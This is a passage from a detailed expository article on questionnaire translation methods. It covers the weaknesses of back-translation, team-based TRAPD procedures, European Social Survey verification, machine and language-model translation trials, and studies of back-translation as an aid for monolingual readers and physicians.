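Smaller medical studies found similar results. Perneger, Leplège and Etter (1999) compared two translations of the SF-36, a widely used health survey, and Coulthard reports that 946 young adults answered both versions a year apart. Hagell and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised comparison of Swedish versions of a questionnaire on living with rheumatoid arthritis. In both studies, the translation method made at most a minor statistical difference, although people did not always find the versions equally accurate or good to read.

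McAllister, Burström and Corrigan (2021), in *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, report a Swedish case that they see as support for Epstein and colleagues. They were adapting an American questionnaire about stigma and mental illness for Swedish doctors, and one item asked whether the doctor would share a carpool with the patient every day. Their expert committee pointed out that carpools are not really part of Swedish life, and after several attempts the question became whether the doctor would drive the person to work if it was convenient to meet. The committee also helped to show that "angry", "irritated" and "aggravated" were too alike in Swedish to justify three questions.

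McAllister and colleagues report that the committee found these problems and the back-translation did not. But they had the questionnaire back-translated only after the committee had worked on it, so there were fewer problems left to find. The case is therefore stronger evidence for using committees than against using back-translation.

### Why faulty wording can leave the answers unchanged

Behr and Braun also tested whether the faults in their German questions affected people's answers. In November 2020, members of an online panel in Germany answered 15 questions, each in a randomly chosen version. Answers to five of the questions differed significantly between versions, meaning the differences were too large to explain easily by chance. Only one of those differences clearly resulted from an error that remained after back-translation.

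Behr, Braun and a colleague also asked some respondents what they had been thinking of when they answered three of the questions. The replies suggest how a doubtful translation can do little damage.

Sometimes the rest of the question makes up for one badly translated word. An English item asked how far air pollution, water pollution and extreme weather had affected the respondent's "neighbourhood", meaning their part of town. One German version used *Nachbarschaft*, which can suggest the people next door. Of those who saw it, 8% thought of their neighbours, compared with nobody who saw *Wohngegend*, "the area where you live". The average answers did not differ between the two versions. Most people probably worked out from the mention of storms and dirty air that the question was about their area.

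In another case, the English question was whether the country should limit immigration to protect "our national way of life". Respondents who saw *Kultur* ("culture") thought more often about language and fundamental values. Those who saw *Lebensweise* ("way of living") more often wrote something that did not answer the follow-up question, typically a hostile remark about immigrants. People who gave either kind of reply tended to be more in favour of limits, so the two versions could produce similar averages even though respondents understood them differently. The researchers offer this explanation only as a suggestion because it rests on fairly small groups.

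Averages also hide mistakes that affect only a few people. Suppose 8% of respondents misread a question and each answers one point too high on a five-point scale. The average rises by 0.08. With 500 people answering each version and a standard deviation of one point, a difference has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant, so researchers would usually miss this mistake.

A mistake that affects everybody can be just as hard to see, depending on the test. Suppose a translator makes one answer option too mild, so that everyone answers half a point too high. Because all the answers shift by the same amount, the correlations between questions don't change, and a researcher who looks only at those correlations will report that the translation works well. But someone who compares the country's average with its neighbour's will get a result that is wrong by half a point.

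Brislin's questionnaire test had a similar weakness. He counted how many people answered "true" to each question in English and in Chamorro, and the counts correlated at 0.89. Coulthard objects that totals do not show which people gave which answers. Two groups could produce the same totals even if half the people in each group answered the opposite way from the other half.

The third German question shows that style can matter too. It asked how angry people felt about differences in wealth. The researchers chose it because the two versions used different words for "wealth", but they later suspected that the wording about anger had more effect on the answers. The back-translation version used the stilted phrase *Ärger verspüren*, roughly "to sense anger", and its scale ended at "extremely great anger". The team's version used the everyday *sich ärgern* and a milder end point. More people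 reported strong anger in the team's version, perhaps because it is easier to admit to being very annoyed than to sensing extremely great anger.

If a researcher needs only an average over a thousand people, back-translation may therefore do nearly as well as a team, at least on questions that are hard to misunderstand. That counts in its favour, since teams cost money. But similar answers show only that the two versions had similar effects. Both may be wrong, or the question may be so robust that almost any translation would have worked. Back-translation could still work poorly on a personality test where every word matters.

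Errors in many texts do not average out. A mechanic follows one manual, and a computer runs the program exactly as written. For an overseer of such a text, the 22 remaining faults are a better guide than the ten questions whose answers did not change. Behr and Braun also make a simpler argument for the team, that researchers who ask people to put effort into answering owe them questions without errors.

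### How likely is an error after a match?

When a text's back-translation matches the original, the chance that the text is still wrong depends on the share of errors that back-translation misses, how many texts were wrong to begin with, and how often a good text comes back looking different.

Let *e* be the error rate, meaning the share of texts that are wrong before anyone checks them. Let *m* be the share of wrong texts that the check misses, and *a* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right texts that come back looking wrong. A text can match in two ways:

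- It is wrong and the check misses it. This happens to a share *em* of all texts.
- It is right and raises no false alarm. This happens to a share (1 - *e*)(1 - *a*).

The chance that a matching text is wrong is the first share divided by the sum of both:

**chance of an error given a match = *em* / (*em* + (1 - *e*)(1 - *a*))**

Suppose a translator gets 20% of survey questions wrong, and 20% of the correct translations differ from the original when translated back. Both figures are assumptions. In the German experiment, *m*, the share of wrong translations whose back-translations still matched the original, was 22 out of 29. At that rate, out of 1,000 questions, about 152 of the 200 wrong translations would match, along with 640 of the 800 correct ones. The overseer would see 792 matches, of which 152, or about 19%, would be wrong.

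Before the check, the chance of an error was 20%. Translating the questions back and comparing them with the originals lowered it by about one percentage point.

The overseer would not learn much from a mismatch either. About 48 of the wrong questions and 160 of the right ones come back looking different, so a question that fails the check has a 23% chance of being wrong. This is because wrong translations match 76% of the time and right ones 80% of the time, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart with this check. If wrong translations matched as often as right ones, a match would carry no information. If they matched more often, as might happen when translators write word for word to please the checker, a match would make an error more likely.

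The result depends heavily on *m*. The next table keeps the other two assumptions the same.

| Share of errors missed | Where the figure comes from | Chance of an error given a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | An imagined, much better check | 3% |
| 38% | 11 of 29, if reviewers noticed half of the 22 remaining faults but nobody fixed them | 11% |
| 76% | 22 of 29, if nobody noticed any of them | 19% |
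| 80% | Wrong translations match as often as right ones | 20% |

The true figure for the German experiment could be well below 19%, because a fault that the reviewers saw and left alone did not produce a match. The sample of 29 faults is also small. Even if it were random, the share of such faults that survives the procedure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 88%, which would put the chance of an error between 15% and 22%.

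The Polish counts don't depend on an assumed error rate or false-alarm rate. If stilted wording counts as a fault, 22 of the 60 resolved items (37%) had one, as did 10 of the 31 that matched (32%), so a match again made a fault only slightly less likely. If only wrong meanings count, 12 of the 60 items were wrong, and none of the 31 matches is known to be. An overseer who cares only about meaning would therefore have learned a good deal from a match in that study. But 31 items are too few to rule out false matches. If one in twenty matches hid a wrong meaning, a sample of 31 would still contain none about a fifth of the time.

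An overseer also usually accepts more than one question. If each matching question has a 19% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a set of ten has an 88% chance of containing at least one error. A better translator would help much more than the check does. If the translator gets only 5% of questions wrong, and the check has the same rates of missed errors and false alarms, a matching question has just under a 5% chance of being wrong.

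## What do survey teams do instead of relying on back-translation?

Large surveys now put most of their effort into producing a better translation to begin with, and they look for the remaining errors by reading the translation itself. The usual procedure is *TRAPD*, short for Translation, Review, Adjudication, Pretesting and Documentation, which the survey researcher Janet Harkness proposed. According to Zavala-Rojas, Behr and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach*, the European Social Survey, the European Values Study and Eurofound's surveys all use versions of it. (Eurofound ran the survey that supplied the *Wahlkampf* and *depressiv* examples.)

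Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, conclude that translating a questionnaire requires people from at least three professions. They explain that a professional translator may not know what a question should measure, a psychiatrist who does know may miss the connotations of a phrase, and neither has necessarily learned how to write answer options.

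### The five steps

| Step | Who takes part | What they must be able to read | Faults it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Two or more translators, at least one of them a professional if possible | Both languages | One translator's misreadings and personal habits, where the drafts differ |
| Review | The translators, a reviewer and often an expert on the topic | Both languages, at least for most of the group | Mistranslations, stiff wording, one term translated in two ways |
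| Adjudication | Someone with authority to approve the text, ideally new to it | Both languages | Bad compromises and questions the review left open |
| Pretesting | People like the future respondents, and an interviewer | The target language | Words that respondents don't know or understand differently |
| Documentation | Everyone above | Both languages, plus a shared language for the notes | Few directly, but later readers can find doubtful choices |

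The translators work separately, so a difference between their drafts marks a place where the source is difficult or a translator made a mistake. If they both make the same mistake, the drafts agree, much as in a false match. But here, other people in the review can still see the mistake because they read the translation.

Mohler and colleagues recommend that in a new team every translator should translate the whole questionnaire. An experienced team can save money by giving out the pages in rotation, with a little overlap, so that each translator comes to the review having worked on some of every topic. Splitting the work can make the wording inconsistent, since one translator may write "job" where another writes "profession", and neither looks wrong by itself.

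At the review meeting, the group goes through the questionnaire one question at a time. Reading the sentences aloud helps, because a phrase that looks fine on paper can sound odd when an interviewer speaks it. Mohler and colleagues warn that people who take criticism badly make poor team members, and that a tired group should stop and meet again later.

The adjudicator then settles whatever the group could not. In a German translation of *The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)*, the adjudicator had taken no part in the earlier steps and compared the competing versions with the English. Many projects merge this job with the reviewer's, which is cheaper but leaves the final decisions to someone who has already worked on the translation.

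Even a careful expert can approve a question that respondents will not understand. One country's version of the European Social Survey translated "herbal remedies" with a word meaning "phytotherapy". An independent assessor judged it correct, but Mohler and colleagues think most people probably would not have understood it. Only the pretest puts the question to people who have not seen the English and don't know the intended meaning.

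### One statement on its way into German

Walde and Völlm translated the Forensic Restrictiveness Questionnaire, which British researchers developed for patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. Patients rate 15 statements about how restricted they feel, such as "Staff respect me as an individual".

Four native German speakers, all of whom had lived in Britain for at least five years, each translated the whole questionnaire. Two were psychiatrists and one was a psychologist. The fourth had a degree in pharmacy, and the researchers hoped that someone outside the field would write more everyday German. None was a professional translator. Three of the four then met Walde by video for 70 minutes and agreed on everything except two sentences of the instructions and one item. Walde settled those the next day with Völlm, who acted as adjudicator.

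The team's version of the statement about respect was *Das Personal respektiert mich als Individuum*. Walde and Völlm then showed the translation to two professional translators, a step that TRAPD does not require. One of them objected that *Individuum* is not an everyday word and might be too difficult for patients with little schooling. No one could think of a common word with the same meaning, so the researchers kept it and asked the patients about it.

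In the first round of interviews, the researchers counted six of nine patients who had trouble with the word. Five patients asked what it meant as soon as they heard the statement. The researchers replaced it with an explanation based on a dictionary entry, changing the statement to say that staff respect the patient "with all my qualities and characteristics". None of the eight patients in the second round had trouble understanding this version. But one disliked *Besonderheiten*, the word for "characteristics", because it could suggest that he was "special" or "nuts". He proposed *als Persönlichkeit*, "as a personality". The final version combines his phrase with part of the dictionary-based explanation: *Das Personal respektiert mich als Persönlichkeit mit all meinen Eigenschaften*.

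Back-translation would have made the worse version look better. *Individuum* translates back as "individual", which matches the original exactly, but most of the patients struggled with the word. The final version translates back as something like "Staff respect me as a personality with all my qualities", and an overseer who reads only English might well ask for a correction.

The patients also found a fault that none of the six translators had noticed. The middle answer on the scale, "not sure", had been translated as *unentschieden*, "undecided". Some patients chose it because certain members of staff treated them well and others didn't, and one pointed out that he was not undecided. The researchers changed the answer to *teils teils*, "partly". The English wording may have the same problem, in which case a more faithful translation would have reproduced it.

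The team also changed its translation of "fair", which appears in one statement about being detained in the hospital and another about the rules on the ward. They first used *fair*, which is also a German word, in both. One of the professional translators suggested *gerecht* instead, because German speakers use *fair* more often about games, sports and people's behaviour. The researchers tried both words on the patients. After the interviews, they chose *gerecht*, which suggests legal justice, for the detention and *fair* for the rules. A back-translator would probably translate both words as "fair".

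Walde and Völlm chose to make their questionnaire work well in Germany, even where that made it less strictly comparable with the British original. A survey meant to compare countries could not always make that choice. Their pretest was also small, with 17 patients, of whom one was a woman and two had schizophrenia. They took the final wording about respect into a pilot study without another round of interviews.

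Interviews about wording have a more general weakness. *A procedure to prevent differences in translated survey items using SQP* (Zavala-Rojas, 2014) cites a study in four languages where the groups differed in how they talked to the interviewer, which is easy to confuse with a difference in how they understood the question. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, has a stronger pretest. It collects an average of more than 200 answers to each item in most countries and drops items that work differently from one country to another. Few surveys have the resources for a pretest of that size.

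### What the notes are for

Of the five steps, documentation matters most to someone who cannot read the translation. In *Documenting Survey Translation*, Behr and Zabal (2020) recommend that a project keep three kinds of record: the instructions given to the translators, the method used and the qualifications of the people involved, and the successive versions of the translation with comments on difficult choices. They also recommend writing any documentation meant for a wider audience in English or another common language.

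A note can also keep someone from wrongly correcting a good translation later. In one country, the only single word for "employees" covered only administrative staff, so the translators wrote the equivalent of "employees and workers". Without a note explaining why, someone comparing the two texts might think "and workers" was a mistake.

Some of this material is public. The European Social Survey's *ESS 2025 Questionnaire (Round 12)* (2026) for Switzerland shows the English questions beside notes on their meaning and the final French, German and Italian versions. But more documentation does not always help. Zavala-Rojas complains that TRAPD produces a large amount of information that nobody analyses systematically, and that the amount varies by country.

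### How a central office governs translations it cannot read

The European Social Survey's central team writes the questions in British English, and a national team in each country translates them. A country needs a version in every language that at least 5% of its population speak as a first language, according to the survey's summary of its rules. Nobody on the central team can read all of these languages.

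The centre therefore requires TRAPD and supplies detailed guidelines and a checklist. It also adds notes to the source questionnaire explaining particular terms. It then has outside *verifiers* read a selection of the translated questions before the pretest. They come from cApStAn, the company that Dept co-founded.

Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) describe verification, in which a verifier who reads both languages checks the translation and records each recommended change as an *intervention*. Each intervention gets a label from a fixed list, such as "untranslated text", "added information" or "annotation not reflected". The verifier may also mark an intervention as key, if the fault could affect how the question works, or as minor.

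In Round 7 of the survey, the national teams had to respond to every intervention by either accepting the change or explaining why they would not. The survey introduced this rule because a team might otherwise skip an important correction it thought unnecessary. The central team therefore has a list of objections and replies for a language it does not know. It can see when a reply is missing or does not answer the objection, though it may not be able to tell who is right about a Hungarian adverb. Harkness and colleagues report that verification has improved the central team's understanding of translation problems in languages it does not know.

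The system depends on the verifiers, who look for different things. Zavala-Rojas reports that the survey's translation experts reviewed Round 6 and found that some verifiers commented mostly on style and others on content. A long list of interventions may reflect a fussy verifier more than a bad translation. National coordinators also said in Round 5 that a verifier needs to know the country as well as the language. Russian differs between Russia, Israel, Estonia and Lithuania, so a verifier who knows only one variety could "correct" a good question.

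### Comparing questions by their features

The central office can also compare some features of the questions directly. It uses *Survey Quality Prediction* (SQP), a program in which a coder describes about 60 features of a question, such as how many answer options it has, whether it mentions both ends of the scale, and whether it includes an instruction for the respondent. The codes mean the same thing in every language, so someone who reads no Estonian can compare the codes for the Estonian version with those for the English.

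In the procedure Zavala-Rojas describes, two experts in questionnaire design code the English question separately, and a third person helps them settle any differences. A proficient speaker of the target language, preferably from the translation team, codes the translation. The central team compares the two sets of codes, rules out coding mistakes, and then asks the national team to explain any remaining differences. Some differences, such as a missing answer option, must be corrected. Others may be unavoidable, since languages need different numbers of words.

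The European Social Survey tried this in Round 5 on 27 items, mostly about the police and the courts, in 24 language versions. In 21 of the 24, the coders found differences from the English that went beyond such things as word counts. After corrections, 11 versions matched the English on these features, up from 3. Another nine teams corrected some differences and kept others, and four corrected none.

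| Feature | English source | Translation | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation of the scale | Present | Missing in one version | The team added it. |
| Layout | Separate questions | One grid of questions in some versions | The teams separated them. |
| Repeated term | "Violent crime" each time | "Aggression" once, "a crime or an offense" later | The word counts revealed the inconsistency. |
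| End of the scale | "Extremely" | "Very" in five languages | Three teams argued that their language had no equivalent adverb. |
| Answer labels | Two words | Whole sentences in Polish and French | The teams kept them to help less educated respondents. |

The last two cases are hard to judge from outside. "Extremely" marks the end of a scale, whereas people can disagree about how much "very" means, so the change could affect the answers. But some teams said their word for "extremely" would make people think of extremists. The long labels came from a question about how quickly the police would arrive after a violent crime. The teams feared "extremely quickly" alone would make people think of fast driving.

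SQP detects differences in form, so it can miss a translation that keeps the form of a question but changes its meaning. *Depressiv* and *deprimiert*, for example, would probably get identical codes, and they have the same number of syllables, which the program also counts. The method still depends on a person who reads the translation. If that coder believes "very" and "extremely" are equally strong, the central office will see no difference.

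The European Social Survey's *ESS R10 Translation Guidelines* (2023) still list SQP coding among the quality checks. The *ESS R11 Translation Guidelines* (2024), for the following round, list verification and a "translation assessment" by Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, where Zavala-Rojas works.

### Changing the source text

Sometimes the best way to fix a translation is to change the source text. Two of the scales in the Round 5 trial caused trouble in several languages. One ended in "not at all often", and the Czech, Slovak, Russian and Polish teams had difficulty with "not at all", which is an English idiom. The other used "successful" and "unsuccessful" to describe the police, and the Spanish, Catalan, French and Finnish teams all replaced those adjectives. Zavala-Rojas concluded that the English wording was at fault, and suggested "never" for the first scale and a more general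 term such as "effective" for the second. A central office that reads none of these languages can still notice that four teams had trouble with the same phrase.

The most thorough version of this idea is decentering, which Werner and Campbell discussed in 1970 and Brislin used on his personality questionnaire. It is manageable with two languages, but with more than twenty, a change in wording that helps one translator can cause problems for another. A survey that repeats its questions for decades also cannot keep rewording them without losing the ability to compare answers over time.

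The European Social Survey uses a more limited method, *advance translation*. Teams translate the English while it is still a draft and report the problems they had, so that the question writers can reword a question or add a note. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) covers the round in which the survey began to do this systematically. Zavala-Rojas says the survey does this by carrying out the team procedure in two languages. She points out that rewording a question to suit those two may create a problem in a third, which the question writers won't hear about until the English is final.

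The survey also used advance translation for its new human values scale, which replaces separate versions for men and women with a single gender-neutral one. This stage produced a detailed list of notes on what the English items mean. A note is often enough to clear up an ambiguity for the translator without changing the English wording.

Overseers can contribute here even if they know no other language. Walde and Völlm's translators could not decide how to translate "activities I find meaningful", so the researchers asked the questionnaire's author. He explained that he meant personal, emotional importance. A court appointment matters objectively, but a visit from the family may mean more to the patient. The German became *die mir wichtig sind*, "that are important to me". The author could settle the question without judging any German because he knew what he had meant. Someone giving instructions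 to an AI system could ask it to list its questions about what they mean before it starts work.

### Why health researchers keep back-translation

Guidelines differ on back-translation. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it for surveys. Walde and Völlm report that the International Test Commission's 2017 guidelines for psychological and educational tests include back-translation, but warn about its shortcomings when researchers use it alone and recommend combining several methods. The guidelines leave the exact steps open.

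Health research has mostly kept back-translation. In a 2005 report for ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research, Wild and colleagues compared guidelines and recommended a ten-step procedure. Two translators produce drafts, and the team merges them before someone translates the result back into the original language for review. Patients then try out the questionnaire. The EORTC, a European cancer research organisation with its own quality-of-life questionnaires, also has translators reconcile two drafts before the back-translation and tests the result on patients. Walde and Völlm cite a review by Acquadro and colleagues in which almost every procedure for translating such questionnaires included a back-translation after the drafts had been merged.

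This is a much better use of back-translation than Brislin's followers often made. The translation has already been through a comparison of drafts, and patients will still see it afterwards, so it is less dangerous if the back-translation matches the original despite an error in the translation. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, the expert committee contributed more than the back-translation, but a project can use both.

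Back-translation also gives the developer a text to discuss. The person who designed a cancer questionnaire may have to approve versions in dozens of languages, and knows better than any translator what each question should measure. Zavala-Rojas has several criticisms of the method but still considers it necessary for a survey's designers to share an understanding of a translation. She uses it in her own paper, putting all her examples of faulty translations back into English because most of her readers could not have followed them otherwise. Her back-translations work well because she already knew what was wrong and chose English that would show it.

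Behr and Zabal quote a Swiss project in which all the forward and backward translators met for two hours with the project leader and several health professionals to go through the German questionnaire and the English back-translation. If the English looked wrong, they could ask the person who had written it. This largely solves the problem of telling whether the error came from the forward translation or the back-translation, but it requires a group of people who can read the German.

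### Machine translation inside the team

Guidelines for international surveys long discouraged machine translation because the results were poor. In 2020, Zavala-Rojas and colleagues tested whether a machine could replace one of the two human translators in TRAPD. Three teams for German and three for Russian worked on 40 questions from two European surveys, split into 268 segments such as sentences or answer options.

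In one team for each language, two people translated from scratch. In the other two teams, a professional translated from scratch while a social scientist corrected a machine translation. One of these teams used *full post-editing*, which meant bringing the machine's text up to the standard of a human translation. The other used *light post-editing*, which meant making the text accurate and understandable without worrying about style. Each team then met to review its translations and agree on a final version. Two trained coders who did not know which team had produced which text looked for errors in the final versions.

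| Language | Two human drafts | One human draft, one machine draft with full editing | One human draft, one machine draft with light editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 36 errors | 43 errors | 79 errors |
| Russian | 44 errors | 37 errors | 41 errors |

Full editing did about as well as two human drafts in both languages. Light editing did as well in Russian, but in German it left 79 errors where the human team left 36. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues play this down as an increase of about "2 units", but their figure of 2.2 is a ratio. The 79 errors were on average no more serious than the human team's, and most were mild.

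Each number in the table comes from a single team of three people, so the German result may be due more to that team than to light editing. The researchers mention early signs that this team discussed the drafts less thoroughly. They also warn that the smooth wording of machine translation can hide errors from the person correcting it, so one of the only two drafts brought to the meeting may still contain them.

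Approval by a human team does not guarantee an error-free translation. In the study by Zavala-Rojas and colleagues, the German text still had about one error for every seven segments after two independent drafts and a review, but in Behr and Braun's experiment, none of the 29 known faults survived the team's review. The difference may come partly from how errors were counted, since Zavala-Rojas and colleagues had coders search the whole text for many kinds of error, including the use of only the masculine word for "citizen". Their teams also did no pretest, which would probably have caught some of the errors.

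More recent trials use language models. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, had GPT-4o mini translate 26 survey items into German and compared the results with a human team's version. Five German speakers familiar with survey translation chose between the two without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the human version, but were unanimous in this for only five items, and more of them preferred the model's version for another five. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas interpret the lack of agreement as a sign that the model was often close to human quality. It could also mean that the judges had different tastes, since they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

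GPT-4o mini did best when its instructions included examples from earlier questionnaires. Many of its mistakes would pass a back-translation. For example, it translated "extremely important" with *extrem*, which in German often suggests something radical or excessive, where the human team had used *äußerst*. It also sometimes turned the interviewer instruction "Code all mentioned" into *Code alle genannten*, leaving the English word "Code" in place. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new, and current models are far stronger, so these mistakes may already be rare.

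*Questionnaires for Everyone* (Haavisto and Welsch, 2024) presents a tool for researchers who cannot afford several translators. It uses DeepL to translate a questionnaire into the target language and back, and GPT-4 to rate the translation and suggest improvements. Users' translations received quality scores similar to those of conventional translations. The tool does not rely on back-translation alone, but its value depends largely on how well GPT-4 reviews translations.

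### What a team costs

Mohler and colleagues argue that translating as a team is no more expensive than other approaches. Someone has to review the translation anyway, and translators who already know the difficult passages do it faster. In a large survey, translation also costs little compared with the interviews.

This is less convincing for smaller projects. One American team whose work Behr and Zabal cite needed 21 hours of meetings to review 503 pages of a Spanish questionnaire. If all three translators attended throughout, the meetings took 63 hours of their time, and they had already divided the translation among themselves to save money. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes a sexual health survey that used TRAPD for four Asian languages on a modest budget. The method found errors, but the project could not pay its reviewers and had trouble recruiting more than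 one for each language.

Walde and Völlm offered to pay their translators, asked colleagues and acquaintances, and advertised in Facebook groups, but still found it very difficult to recruit people who knew both countries well. Translators also need more than language skills. Zavala-Rojas cites an evaluation of five TRAPD projects by Willis and colleagues, who found that success depended heavily on how well team members understood the purpose of the translation.

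An overseer who knows nobody suitable also has trouble choosing a team. Mohler and colleagues recommend checking the first tenth of a new translator's work and starting again with someone else if it is poor, because more training is unlikely to help. But this check requires someone who can read the translation. For projects that can afford only one translator, they suggest inviting bilingual people to the review. These people might be unable to write a usable translation, but they can probably comment usefully on one they have read beforehand.

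## Does a back-translation help people who read only one of the languages?

Someone who cannot find or pay a bilingual reviewer still has to decide whether to use the translation. Machine translation researchers have studied this situation by showing people a translation in a language they don't read, adding a back-translation or some other aid, and recording whether their decisions improve.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 people in the United States who spoke English and knew little or no Spanish. With a back-translation, the share of right decisions rose from 60% to 72%. Readers still accepted 38% of the bad translations.

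### Would you send this to your neighbour?

The participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to share a Spanish translation with a neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They decided first from the English and Spanish alone, then again with an aid, which was the same kind throughout for each person. After the researchers excluded one participant who failed the attention checks, 18 people remained for each aid.

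A majority of five bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations good enough to share and ten not good enough. The researchers had used GPT-4o to plant the errors in human translations, for example by leaving out a phrase or replacing a word with its opposite.

One group saw highlights on the Spanish words that an error-detection model flagged as wrong. Another read a short assessment of the translation, written by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. A third saw a back-translation from Google Translate. The last group saw a table of questions about the English sentence, with one column of answers taken from the original and another from the back-translation. Matching answers were orange and differing answers were blue.

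| Aid | Right decisions, without and with the aid | Confidence-weighted accuracy, without and with the aid | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error highlights | 59.3%, 64.7% | 0.156, 0.239 | 10.0% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4%, 69.3% | 0.232, 0.353 | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3%, 71.6% | 0.188, 0.388 | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9%, 76.5% | 0.282, 0.488 | 7.8% |

*Confidence-weighted accuracy* adds a fifth of a point per step of confidence for a right decision and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. The average can run from -1 to 1, and confident mistakes lower it the most. *Over-reliance* here is the share of all decisions that people changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid.

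Summaries of the study disagree about which aid did best. Ki and colleagues favour the question table, whereas Oksanen writes that back-translation raised accuracy the most and led to the least over-reliance. The group with the table had the highest final accuracy, but it had also been the most accurate before it saw any table. Back-translation raised accuracy slightly more (11.3 percentage points against 10.6), while the table raised the confidence-weighted score slightly more. With 18 people in each group, these differences are too small to show which aid is better, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

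The other aids were less useful. Highlights did not significantly improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because they marked words the readers could not understand. One participant complained that knowing a word was wrong was pointless without knowing what it meant.

People rated the model's explanation and the back-translation equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although the explanation led them to change nearly twice as many right decisions to wrong ones. In most of those changes (31 of 48), they rejected a good translation, which would have taken a bilingual reviewer some time but done the neighbour no harm.

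### Readers still accept bad translations

Readers rejected about half of the bad translations before they saw a back-translation and 62% after. With the back-translation, they accepted about four in five of the good ones.

The group made 180 decisions about bad translations. In 37, the reader first accepted the translation and then rejected it after seeing the back-translation. In 16, the reader had rightly asked for a bilingual review and then changed their mind. In 52, the reader accepted the bad translation both times. False matches may explain some of these mistakes. In others, the error was probably still visible in the English, but the reader overlooked it or thought it didn't matter.

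People who don't read Spanish made the right decision about 62% of the time without any help. Most of them could recognise a few Spanish words, and many medical words look similar in the two languages, which probably helped. Someone who doesn't read Chinese would recognise much less in a Chinese text.

### Doctors and discharge instructions

An earlier study, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), used errors that an older version of Google Translate itself made when translating into Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from a San Francisco hospital's emergency department discharge instructions, deliberately including many that were likely to cause trouble, such as those containing words with several meanings. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate. They also thought nine posed at least a moderate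 risk to the patient, including one that could have been life-threatening.

Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese then decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with it. For the second decision, 35 of them saw a back-translation. The other 30 saw a label from a *quality estimation* model, a program that scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. The label indicated whether the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

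The labels did more for the physicians' decisions overall. Their average confidence-weighted score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (on a different scale from the table above), while the group with back-translations went only from 7.9 to 8.6, a change that could easily be chance. On the dangerous sentences, however, back-translation did much better. These are the sentences for which the researchers give separate results:

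| What the instruction was about | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which epilepsy medicines to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
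| Why the patient had fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality model had labelled two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the original, and a physician who sees only that label has no way to question it. Back-translation doesn't always help, as the instruction about ibuprofen shows, but it let the physicians use medical knowledge that the model lacked. For example, a physician who sees a garbled antibiotic dose in the back-translation knows at once that it matters.

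Back-translation did little to improve the overall score because it also made physicians more reluctant to accept good translations. Physicians given back-translations did better than those given quality labels on the inadequate translations but worse on the adequate ones. One back-translation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The meaning is clear enough, but a physician might hesitate because they can't tell whether the Chinese is equally clumsy.

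An average score weights these mistakes equally, but in a hospital, rejecting a good translation may mean another call to an interpreter, while accepting a bad one may mean that a patient takes the wrong dose. If missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, back-translation was the better aid in this study.

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a mistake from earlier research that a back-translation would probably have exposed. The English instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine" until patients had spoken to their kidney doctor, meaning that they should stop taking it. The Chinese translation meant that they should keep taking it.

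Deng and colleagues also interviewed 20 American clinicians, who often run a similar check on human interpreters. They ask the interpreter to repeat in English what the patient was told, and compare how long the interpreter spent on each version. They also use *teach-back*, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. Teach-back is closer to the pretests that survey teams run, because it can reveal that a patient has misunderstood an accurate translation. However, the patient's answer also has to go through the interpreter.

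### More confidence, but not better translations

The participants in these two studies could only accept or reject a translation, whereas someone using a translation website can also reword the original and try again. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested this kind of rewording with translation systems that are now several generations old.

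In the study, 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, for translation into Czech or Estonian. They saw different combinations of aids for different messages and could revise their English as often as they liked. Native speakers then rated the translations.

Back-translation raised the writers' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change the quality of the translations. This may be partly because the translations were already good, averaging 4.19 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Confidence was a poor guide to quality overall, with a correlation of only 0.14.

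The writers' revisions suggest another reason. Zouhar and colleagues compared earlier complete drafts with the final versions. When back-translation was the only aid, the revised English was easier to translate, and the translations matched it 0.33 points better. But the English had moved 0.24 points away from the message the writer was supposed to send. The translation ended up only 0.10 points closer to that message, which could be chance.

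Some revisions worked well. One writer's "I teach my son English" was translated with the Czech word for an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed this. But when another writer changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", the translation used a Czech word for something obsolete.

Brislin's decentering carries the same risk. Someone who keeps rewording a request until the back-translation matches it may end up with an excellent translation of a slightly different request. They should compare the last back-translation with both their latest wording and what they originally wanted.

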